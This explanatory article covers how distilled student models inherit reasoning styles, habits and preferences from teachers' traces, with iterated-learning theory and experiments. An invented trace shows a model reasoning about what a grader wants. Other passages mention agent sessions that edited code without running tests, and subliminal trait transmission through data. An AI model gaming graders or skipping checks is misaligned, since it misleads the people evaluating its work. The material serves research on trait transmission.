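# What one model's reasoning traces pass on to the models trained on them

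## What does it mean to train one model on another's reasoning traces?

Distillation trains a language model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher. Since early 2025 those outputs have often been reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Developers do this mainly to improve the student's skills. Training a small model on a strong model's worked solutions makes it better at mathematics and programming, at much lower cost than having it find the methods by trial and error. But a worked solution also has a tone, a habitual order of work, and sometimes an opinion. A fast-growing body of experiments tests how much of that the student learns as well, and whether it lasts when the student becomes a teacher in turn.

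Training on another model's reasoning traces is common. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 550-billion-parameter model, names the teachers. DeepSeek models wrote 3.7 million of its mathematics samples, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b wrote 3.5 million traces for competitive programming. Models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI supplied recorded search sessions. Other developers use traces that someone else has already collected. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes training on a public NVIDIA dataset written mostly by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Although Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is a complaint about rivals, it describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that the leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

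### One distillation run

Most later work follows a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company gathered problems with answers it could check, sampled several responses to each from an intermediate version of its model, and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, and the company added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other everyday tasks. The mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

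Smaller models were then trained on the collection and finally tested on new problems. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a student with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and one with 14 billion scored 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 79.8%.

The training step in the middle is supervised fine-tuning. The student reads the problem and the trace up to some point, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then shifts its weights so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. For a problem $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss

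$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_s$ is the student's probability and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. A token to which the student already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. One to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Tokens that surprise the student therefore drive most of the learning, whatever they happen to be about.

An invented record shows why that matters:

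> Problem: Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost, in pounds?
>
> Trace: Okay, twelve pens. First, how many groups of three? 12 ÷ 3 = 4. Each group costs £2, so 4 × 2 = 8. Wait, let me check that. One pen is about 67p, and 12 × 0.67 is roughly 8. Good. The grader probably wants a bare number, so no pound sign.
>
> Answer: 8

Only part of this trace is arithmetic. "Okay" and "Wait, let me check that" are matters of style. The model also follows a procedure of splitting the problem up, computing, and then checking by a different method. The last sentence is a guess about the test, which wasn't needed to solve the problem. Because the answer is right, filtering for correct answers keeps the whole trace, and the training loss gives "grader" the same weight as "4".

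Developers deliberately chose some of the style found in real traces. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite early traces in a conversational first person, and then had a model rewrite many more in the same style, because users found it more engaging. An earlier version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person. A published sample from the finished collection contains "Hmm" and "Wait a second". If a student model trained at another company writes this way, the cause may be DeepSeek's product decision.

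Correct results can also come with bad working habits. In tasks where a model repairs software by issuing commands, the NVIDIA team found that raw sessions, even successful ones, "would teach undesirable behaviors". For example, it discarded sessions in which the model kept reverting its own edits or changed code without ever running the tests.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student on one token at each position, the one the teacher happened to write. If the teacher gave "So" a probability of 60% and "Wait" a probability of 40% at some point in a trace, the text records only the one it wrote.

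A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match all of them at every position. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, write this loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_s(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

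where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. On average this has the same target as fine-tuning on the teacher's text, since the two losses differ only by the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot change. What differs is the amount of information per token: the student sees at once what it could otherwise only estimate from many sampled traces. In practice that can be a large difference. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that plain fine-tuning left a 3-billion-parameter model verbose and repetitive, with some outputs that never ended. Matching the probabilities of a teacher, Magistral Small 1.2, reduced the verbosity.

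Both methods have the student practise on text that the teacher wrote. If the student later makes an early slip that the teacher would never make, it ends up in a situation it has not seen in training. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text while the teacher only scores it, token by token. Thinking Machines compares the older approach to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, and the on-policy one to having a coach grade each of your own moves. The loss is

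$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_s}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

This is again a KL divergence, but with student and teacher swapped, which changes which errors are penalised most. Matching the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text heavily penalises the student for neglecting something the teacher does, while the on-policy loss penalises it for doing something the teacher would not do. Suppose the teacher splits 60/40 between "So" and "Wait", and the student always writes "So". The on-policy penalty at that token is only 0.51, while the matching loss grows without limit as the student's probability of "Wait" approaches zero. An on-policy student can therefore settle on one of the teacher's habits and drop the others. It also gets no score for a token it never generates, which is one reason to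 fine-tune on the teacher's traces first and distil on-policy afterwards.

On-policy distillation has spread quickly because it takes little compute. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to bring a student to 67.6% on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 hours to reach 74.4%. Several developers now use it to merge specialist models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a single student that learns from separate expert models in fields such as mathematics and coding, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples. DeepSeek-V4 and Solar Open 2 also combine methods, since the student writes the text but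 learns from the teacher's full probabilities at each position.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

All of these methods leave open which weights the training may change. Full fine-tuning can change every one. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

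where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the size of the change. The rank $r$ limits the number of independent directions in which training can move the matrix. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536, or 0.4% of that.

LoRA often teaches a skill as well as full fine-tuning does. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and fell behind once the data exceeded what its small matrices could hold. Models with equal scores can still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) analysed the weight matrices that the two methods produce and found that their structure is very different.

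The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning may matter more for side effects than for skill. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher's fondness for an animal could reach students through lists of numbers at some LoRA ranks, but that the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports an exception, in which fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher still generated more cats than the original model did. So a result from LoRA students may not hold for fully fine-tuned ones.

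### What can travel, and how to show that it did

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves, which can be a style, a working habit, a preference or a value. For example, a model has a disposition to check its work if it checks most of its answers on many kinds of problem, but a single "Wait, let me check" isn't enough.

A disposition can pass to a student through the visible form of the text, such as its length, its phrasing and how often it backtracks. Teachers differ a good deal in these features. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter student on traces from three teachers. gpt-oss-120b's traces were much shorter than the student's own and lacked its frequent backtracking, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's were longer. The student gained most from the smallest teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers suspect that the larger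 teachers helped less partly because of these mismatches and partly because their reasoning was more complex.

A trace can also pass on a disposition through its visible content. The remark about the grader in the pen problem states a concern, and a student trained on thousands of such remarks may come to share it. A reader can find and delete these remarks, but would not notice statistical patterns such as a slight excess of certain digits or of one synonym over another. Nief's number lists passed on a trait through such patterns. Researchers call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a trait from data that never mention it. Because one trace can carry a disposition by all these routes at once, deleting the remark about the grader may not remove the habit of thinking about graders.

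Showing that a student picked up a trait from its teacher requires comparing it with two other models. One is its base model, the model before it was trained on the teacher's data, which gives the starting point. The other is a student of the same base, trained on the same problems by a teacher without the trait, which separates the teacher's trait from the effect of training in general. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student checks its work on 60% of problems after training on a teacher that checks constantly. Its base model may already have checked on 20%, and the other student might reach 50%, because practice with long reasoning encourages checking. Then only 10 of the 40 points gained are due to the teacher's habit. Sometimes the base model is enough to show that little was passed on. One of Nief's students mentioned wolves in 10.3% of its answers about favourite animals, but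 the original model already did so in 8.9%.

If a base model has already been trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces, a student built on it may sound like DeepSeek-R1 whichever model's traces it is later trained on. *Learning to Reason* (2025) compared students built on two base models, one of which had received DeepSeek-R1 traces during an earlier stage of training. The researchers chose the other, Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407, because it came out before reasoning models existed.

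### Lineages

When a student's outputs train a further model, the result is a lineage, and an experimenter has to decide what each generation starts from. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran both versions. In one, every generation restarts from the same initial model $M_0$:

$$M_j = \mathrm{Train}(M_0, D_j), \qquad D_{j+1} \sim M_j.$$

Here $D_j$ is the data that the previous generation wrote. That generation can influence the next only through this dataset, so the set-up resembles iterated learning, the study of chains in which each learner learns from the previous one's behaviour. In the other version, training continues on the same weights, so that $M_j = \mathrm{Train}(M_{j-1}, D_j)$. A trait can then survive even if the new data show no sign of it, and small changes in the same direction can accumulate.

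Commercial models have both kinds of ancestors. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with two rounds of on-policy distillation and started the second round's new teachers from the first round's student, which is continued training. Training a new base model on an older model's text is closer to a restart, and it can happen unintentionally. Guo and colleagues note that the web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models.

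Some developers have allegedly trained their models on other companies' models without permission. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make similar charges against six Chinese developers, including Z.AI. If the charges are right, then Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learned from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.AI models, is probably two generations removed from Claude and other American models, though nobody at NVIDIA planned this.

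## What does iterated-learning theory predict will survive repeated transmission?

Psychologists studied repeated transmission long before anyone trained one language model on another's text. In 1932 Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which one person studied a story or picture and later reproduced it from memory, the next person studied that reproduction, and so on. Some details were lost and others were added, and Bartlett concluded that the material drifted towards what the participants already expected. This was hard to check because stories are difficult to measure and nobody had recorded the participants' expectations beforehand.

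In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) passed invented languages along chains of participants. The first participant tried to memorise random pairings of pictures and labels. The labels that participant then produced became the language the second participant had to learn. Over the generations the languages became easier to learn and more structured, although nobody had designed the structure.

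One explanation is the transmission bottleneck, the limited sample of behaviour each learner learns from. Suppose a red circle is called "nepo", a red square "nelu" and a blue circle "wapo". A learner who has never seen the word for a blue square can guess "walu". If the labels were arbitrary, the learner would have to invent one, and the old word would be lost. Regular patterns can therefore survive a bottleneck that arbitrary ones can't. Something similar may hold for language models. A student model could pick up a general habit of checking from a few hundred reasoning traces, but a quirk its teacher shows on only one kind of problem will disappear if no trace covers that kind.

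The bottleneck is only part of the explanation. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out mathematically where such chains end up and found that, for one kind of learner, the size of the bottleneck does not affect the outcome.

### Bayes' rule along a chain

Their learners see some data $d$ and consider several hypotheses $h$ about what produced it. For a student model, $d$ would be the teacher's traces, and $h$ might be a disposition such as always checking the answer. Before seeing any data, the learner gives each hypothesis a probability $P(h)$, the prior. Bayes' rule turns this into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in:

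$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}, \qquad P(d) = \sum_{h} P(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

The term $P(d \mid h)$, the likelihood, is the probability of seeing these data if the hypothesis is true.

Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. The prior includes anything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to reach, such as memory limits and what the learner knows from elsewhere, so it need not be innate. A student model's prior would include whatever its base model picked up in earlier training.

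In the chain, each learner sees the data from its predecessor, chooses a hypothesis, and generates new data from it. The probability that a learner chooses hypothesis $i$ when its teacher held hypothesis $j$ is

$$q_{ij} = \sum_d P(\text{choose } i \mid d)\,P(d \mid j).$$

This makes the sequence of hypotheses a Markov chain, in which each hypothesis depends only on the one before, because a student has access to its grandteacher only through its teacher's data. The numbers $q_{ij}$ determine the chain's long-run behaviour, and they depend on how a learner uses its posterior to choose a hypothesis.

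### Samplers end at their prior

One possibility is that the learner samples. A sampler who gives a hypothesis a posterior of 0.7 adopts it seven times out of ten. Suppose that the teachers' hypotheses happen to be distributed according to the prior. The probability that a student adopts hypothesis $i$ is then

$$\sum_j q_{ij}P(j) = \sum_d P(i \mid d)\sum_j P(d \mid j)P(j) = \sum_d P(i \mid d)P(d) = P(i)\sum_d P(d \mid i) = P(i).$$

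The second step uses the definition of $P(d)$, and the third uses Bayes' rule. The last holds because the probabilities of all possible datasets add up to one. So if one generation matches the prior, the next one does too. By a standard theorem, the chain also approaches the prior from any starting point, as long as learners can get from every hypothesis to every other and don't cycle between them with a fixed period.

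The first teacher's data enter the chain once, while the prior enters again at every generation, so the first teacher's influence fades. The exception is a chain in which every dataset identifies with certainty the hypothesis that produced it. In that case, every learner adopts its teacher's hypothesis, and the first teacher's is passed on indefinitely.

A small example with invented numbers shows how quickly the first teacher's influence fades. Let hypothesis A be "check every answer" and B "don't check". The learners' priors are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and each datum points to the true hypothesis with probability 0.9. The first teacher holds B and passes on a single datum. With probability 0.9 it points to B, and the student's posterior for A is

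$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.14.$$

With probability 0.1 the datum misleadingly points to A, and the posterior for A is 0.93. On average the student adopts A with probability $0.9 \times 0.14 + 0.1 \times 0.93 = 0.22$. If the teacher had held A, the same calculation would give 0.85. The difference between the two, 0.63, is how much the teacher's choice still matters after one generation. If $p_n$ is the probability that learner $n$ holds A, then

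$$p_{n+1} - 0.6 = 0.63\,(p_n - 0.6).$$

With one datum per generation, each generation multiplies the distance to the prior by 0.63, so the distance takes ten generations to fall below a hundredth of its original size. With two data, the factor is 0.78 and it takes 19 generations, but the chain still ends at 0.6. For samplers, then, the bottleneck affects only how fast the chain converges.

With ten data points the factor is already 0.998, and the distance takes about 330 generations to halve. Language models train on far more data than this, and the DeepSeek collection contained about 800,000 samples. Even if only a small fraction of a training set bears on a disposition, a sampler would inherit the disposition almost perfectly. A trait could therefore last through every generation a company is likely to train, even though the first teacher's influence mathematically vanishes in the end.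 Griffiths and Kalish saw early signs of this persistence in their simulations, where learners who received ten examples often kept the same language for several generations.

Those simulations also test the bottleneck explanation of structure. Each language had words for four meanings. Four of the 260 possible languages were compositional, meaning that each part of a word stood for one part of the meaning, and the others assigned whole words arbitrarily. When the compositional languages had a combined prior of 0.5, samplers used them about half the time. At a prior of 0.01 these languages were rare, and changing the number of examples per generation didn't make them more common. In these simulations, passing easily through a bottleneck didn't help a language unless the learners' priors favoured it.

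### Maximisers can magnify a weak bias

A maximiser always adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior. In the example above, two data that agree settle the matter. When they disagree they cancel out, and the maximiser falls back on the prior and picks A. A student of an A teacher therefore switches to B only if both data mislead, which has a probability of 0.01. A student of a B teacher switches to A if at least one datum misleads, with a probability of 0.19. The long-run share of A is

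$$\frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.01} = 0.95.$$

The prior of 0.6 matters only as a tie-breaker. Any prior from 0.51 to about 0.988 would give the same 0.95. Above that, the learner would not choose B even after seeing two data pointing to it.

With one datum there are no ties. The maximiser simply follows the datum, each hypothesis gets lost equally often, and the chain settles at 0.5, as though the learners had no preference at all. These are the probabilities of A in chains whose first teacher held B:

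| Generation | Samplers, one datum | Samplers, two data | Maximisers, one datum | Maximisers, two data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Long run | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths concluded from results like this that cultural transmission can turn a very small bias towards regularity into a strong regularity in the language. A linguist who finds a feature in nearly every language therefore can't infer that people have a strong preference for it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* goes further and suggests that the strength of a bias may be unrelated to how strongly it shows up across languages.

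The reverse can happen too. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, simulated maximisers whose priors for three hypotheses were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With one datum per generation, this strong preference had no effect, and each hypothesis accounted for a third of the chain. With two, the chain exaggerated it, giving shares of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03.

So it matters whether a student model is more like a sampler or a maximiser. Griffiths and Kalish note that researchers have interpreted gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, as a search for the most probable hypothesis. This would make a student model a kind of maximiser, although a trained model usually samples its text. If so, a slight tendency in the base model could grow large over a few generations even if nobody chose teachers for that tendency, and a developer who measured only the first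 student might not notice.

### A test with people

The theory predicts that chains starting from very different teachers should converge on the same result. An experiment at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested this with 288 psychology undergraduates. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and predicted the height of a vertical one. After 50 rounds of training with feedback, the student made 50 more predictions without feedback, which became the training data for the next student. Earlier research had shown that people learn most easily when a longer bar goes with a taller one.

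There were 32 chains of nine people. In a quarter of the chains, the first person learned that heights rose with lengths, and in another quarter that they fell. The others started from a U-shaped relationship or from random pairings. In 28 of the 32 chains, the answers became a rising straight line, usually within a few generations. Three chains settled on a falling line, and one hadn't settled by the end.

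This is good evidence that the learners' expectations can overwrite what the first teacher taught. It doesn't show whether people are samplers or maximisers, because the 28 chains could have come from samplers with a strong preference for rising lines or from maximisers with a weak one. Nine generations are also too few to be sure that the chains had reached their long-run distribution, particularly as 11 chains passed through a falling line at some point.

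### Chains of language models

Researchers were already running transmission chains with large language models in 2023, and in 2024 several groups related such chains to iterated-learning theory. Nearly all of these early experiments passed text from one prompt to the next without changing the models' weights. They therefore show what happens when a model reads its own or another model's output, not what happens when a student is trained on it. They also used models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.

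Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, divide each generation into three phases. In the imitation phase, the model learns from its predecessor's data. In the interaction phase it uses what it has learned on some task, which rules out hypotheses that don't work. In the transmission phase it picks the most probable remaining hypothesis and generates data for the next model. Their Proposition 1 states that if all the models share the prior $P_0(h)$, then after enough generations

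$$P_{\text{model}}(h) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $h^*$ is a stationary point of the prior, such as a local peak, among the hypotheses that survive the interaction phase. In other words, the models' beliefs collapse onto one favourite. The interaction phase can change which one by excluding the others.

That conclusion is stronger than the one Griffiths and Kalish reached for maximisers, whose chains keep some variation around the favourite. In the worked example, the maximisers never settle on A completely, and with one datum they don't favour it at all. Proposition 1 is more useful for predicting the direction of change than for describing where a real chain must end.

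The main experiments used a puzzle in which some objects turn on a light. A model saw examples, such as "B and C: undetermined" and "A, B and C: on", and wrote a rule giving each object's role. It then used the rule to generate new examples for the next model. Five objects with three possible roles each allow 243 rules. Ren and colleagues ran these chains with versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B. The models' uncertainty over the rules fell almost to zero within a few generations.

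The researchers couldn't measure the prior directly, because a model needs at least one example before it can propose a rule. Instead, they introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding to the prompt an irrelevant reminder to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made the models more likely to guess that the screen's role was "off", although the examples gave no reason to. The guess became more common over the generations, and it spread faster when the prompt encouraged it more strongly. Its spread also depended on how tightly the examples constrained the rule. When they constrained it only weakly, the guess became dominant under five of the six prompts tested.

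In a further test, Ren and colleagues started each chain with eight examples that fitted a target rule in which the screen was off. Some chains had no interaction phase. In others the model checked its own rule against the eight examples, or an outside program did so. The figures are the average number of the eight examples that the final rule got right, and the share of chains whose final rule got all eight right and had the screen off:

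| Model | No check | Model checks itself | Outside program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (older version) | 4.8; 15% | 7.0; 20% | 7.7; 45% |
| GPT-3.5 (newer version) | 5.6; 0% | 6.6; 35% | 7.4; 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4; 30% | 7.0; 15% | 7.5; 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5; 10% | no usable result | 6.5; 30% |

Without a check, the chains lost track of the original examples as errors built up. An outside check helped all four models. Self-checking was less reliable. It halved the share of chains that reached the target with Claude 3 Haiku, and Mixtral broke the instructions too often to give a result. Even with the outside check, about half the chains or more missed the target in three of the four models. If Proposition 1 described the process exactly, and the planted bias and the check both worked perfectly, nearly all should have reached it.

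In the second set of experiments, models were asked to invent acronyms but not to state a rule, so the hypothesis stayed hidden. The researchers counted common English words as easy acronyms and expected the model to favour them because it had seen them more often in training. When 20% of the starting examples were easy, the share rose to 94% by the final generation; when 10% were easy, it rose to 44%. Passing on only hard examples kept the share between 22% and 50%, depending on the starting mix. This selection could limit the preference for easy acronyms, but it seldom pushed their share below the starting level.

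Ren and colleagues changed model weights only in their last experiment. They trained Llama 2 7B over several rounds on rankings of its own answers, and the answers kept getting longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this down. Llama was trained on preferences rather than to imitate a teacher, but the result shows how a side effect can build up while developers are selecting for something else.

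In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran chains of predictions to measure GPT-4's priors, since the theory predicts that a chain of samplers ends at the prior. In one task they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. Each task used 100 chains of 12 steps. GPT-4's most common predictions matched those of people in earlier experiments for quantities such as lifespans, baking times and the length of poems. GPT-4 predicted the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs more accurately than people, who tend to guess too high.

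A chain that settles down hasn't necessarily settled on a prior. The best check in the paper used the distribution from the chains to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about cause and effect. For questions about whether a protein switches genes on, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior that treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For questions about whether it switches them off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the chain-based predictions had a slightly larger average error than those from the flat prior. The chains recovered something about the model, but it added little to the predictions.

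In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated the chance of heads, and the researchers used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. Over time most estimates moved close to 0 or 1, and human chains show a similar pattern. A learner that only repeated the observed proportion would also drift to the extremes, because after ten heads in a row it would put the chance of heads at 1 and never see tails again. The drift therefore may not reflect GPT-4's prior, which is how Zhu and Griffiths interpret it. A lineage of models could lose a rare habit in the same way, if one generation's sample happened not to contain it.

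Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, avoid talking about priors, because they doubt that language models have them in the way people do. They look for attractors instead, meaning values towards which a text drifts wherever it starts. They passed 20 texts written by people through chains of 50 steps, with six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For each property of the text, such as its length, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

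$$x_{\text{final}} = I + s\,x_{\text{initial}}.$$

The attractor is the point where the final value equals the initial value, which is $I/(1-s)$ for a line with intercept $I$ and slope $s$. Its strength is one minus the absolute value of the slope. With a slope of 0.2, for example, a fifth of the initial differences between texts remain at the end, and the strength is 0.8.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and in most chains it quickly fell to almost nothing. Attractors were strongest when models were told to continue the text and weakest when they were told to rephrase it, so a model's own tendencies mattered most when the task gave it the most freedom. If this carries over to training, a trace's style should drift more easily than its arithmetic, which a filter for correct answers constrains.

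The changes also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o mini made them longer. The first step sometimes didn't predict the later ones. When the models were asked to take inspiration from the texts, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. Perez and colleagues also compared models before and after they had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning strengthened the attractor for toxicity and moved the one for length, so developers can change what these chains converge on.

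### Where real lineages depart from the theory

Griffiths and Kalish describe their model as an account of the problem that learners solve, and leave open how they solve it. Gradient training may solve a somewhat different problem, and Zhu and Griffiths describe neural networks as "far from being idealized Bayesian learners". A Bayesian learner gains nothing from reading the same evidence twice, but developers often train a student on the same traces several times. If the samplers in the worked example read their one datum twice and count it as two, their chain settles at 0.52 for A instead of 0.6. Ren and colleagues reply that any training that makes the predecessor's samples more probable also favours the dispositions that could have produced them. That is reasonable, but it gives only the direction of the change. How far a student moves depends on choices such as the learning rate, which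 have no counterpart in Bayes' rule.

The theory also assumes that every learner starts from the same prior. Roe and colleagues tested two designs, and this assumption fits the one in which each generation restarts from the same base model, but not the one in which training continues on the same weights. In the second design, each generation starts with the previous one's beliefs, and a Bayesian learner's beliefs don't change on average when it learns from data it generated itself. In the worked example, the first student of a B teacher adopts A with probability 0.22. If every later generation carried on from that student's beliefs, individual chains would drift by chance towards certainty in A or B. The average would stay at 0.22 instead of returning to 0.6, so the first teacher's influence would be permanent.

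Students also differ from their teachers in size, architecture and earlier training. Ren and colleagues say their analysis doesn't strictly cover a strong model trained on a weaker one's data, though they expect it to hold partially if the two models learned from similar text. When learners have unequal biases, the result can differ from the average. Suppose half the learners have a prior of 0.5 for A and half have a prior of 0.99. The average is 0.745, but a chain that draws learners at random from the two groups, with one datum per generation, settles at 0.85. Learners in the second group hardly respond to the data, so they return the chain to A whenever they are drawn, while those in the first group pass on whatever they receive. *When extremists win* (2018) finds more generally that the learners with the most extreme biases often distort the outcome, which may match neither any individual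 nor the average. For a mixed lineage, this suggests looking first at the model that responds least to its training data.

When learners have several teachers, a population can end up far from the prior. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) simulated an infinitely large population of samplers with two possible languages. When each learner had one teacher, each language's share of speakers ended up matching its prior probability. When each utterance could come from a different teacher, one language became dominant. With a prior of only 0.51 for the first language, three utterances per learner and an even start, 98% of the population ended up speaking that language. With a prior of 0.6, the second language still became dominant if fewer than about 45% of the population spoke the first at the start. The starting mix therefore had a permanent effect, which it never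 has in a simple chain of samplers.

This happens because the learners assume all their data come from one language. Smith set the error rate at 5%, so a learner who hears two utterances that fit the first language and one that fits the second considers the first 19 times better supported. The majority language therefore gets more than its share of learners, and its lead grows with every generation. More data make this worse. Ferdinand and Zuidema found that two samplers per generation were enough to stop the outcome from matching the prior, because no learner considers that the data might come from a mixture of two languages.

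Smith points out that learners who realised they had several teachers might behave differently. A language model may be able to do this, since it doesn't need to have the same disposition on every task. Nemotron 3 Ultra learned mathematics from DeepSeek models and competitive programming from gpt-oss-120b, so it could in principle have learned to reason like the DeepSeek models on equations and like gpt-oss-120b on code.

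## Does a distilled student reason like its teacher or like itself?

A distilled student usually picks up the surface habits of its training traces in a single round of training. Whether it also learns the reasoning behind those habits is less clear, and depends on the student, the task and what researchers measure.

The clearest case of copying comes from chemistry. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict a chemical reaction's main product from its ingredients. The teacher, the open-weight model Kimi K3, wrote traces for 40,000 reactions. The student, Qwen3-8B, learned to reproduce those traces through supervised fine-tuning.

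To measure backtracking, the researchers counted phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively", using a list they had fixed in advance. Before training, every trace from Qwen3-8B contained at least one of them. Kimi K3's traces rarely did, and after training neither did the student's:

| Source of the traces | Traces with any backtracking | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens |
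|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3 (the training data) | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student after training on them | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| After training on its own correct traces | 13.6% | 0.32 |
| After preference training | 14.6% | 0.33 |

Traces from the original Qwen3-8B averaged 3,934 tokens, which works out to about 47 such phrases per trace. One round of training removed nearly all of them.

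In the last two rows, the student learned from its own traces. The researchers sampled eight traces per reaction, kept the 47,492 that reached the correct product, and trained the student further on them. Then they sampled sixteen traces per reaction and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. Preference training on these pairs made the correct trace more probable relative to the incorrect one. Each stage continued training from the previous stage's weights, and backtracking rose only slightly across the stages. A harder test would restart from the original Qwen3-8B at each generation, so that the base model's habit of reconsidering could return.

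The traces don't show how Kimi K3 normally reasons. The researchers gave it the correct product and asked for a concise explanation of 150 to 300 words under five fixed headings. They also left Kimi K3's hidden reasoning out of the data, so the student learned to write a finished explanation where it would normally think. Aneesh and colleagues say they can't tell whether the lack of backtracking came from the visible product or from the prompt.

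Other work suggests that giving a teacher the answer could be enough to change how its students reason. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which teachers that were given the answer stopped using words like "wait" and "perhaps". Students trained to match these teachers became worse at correcting their own mistakes.

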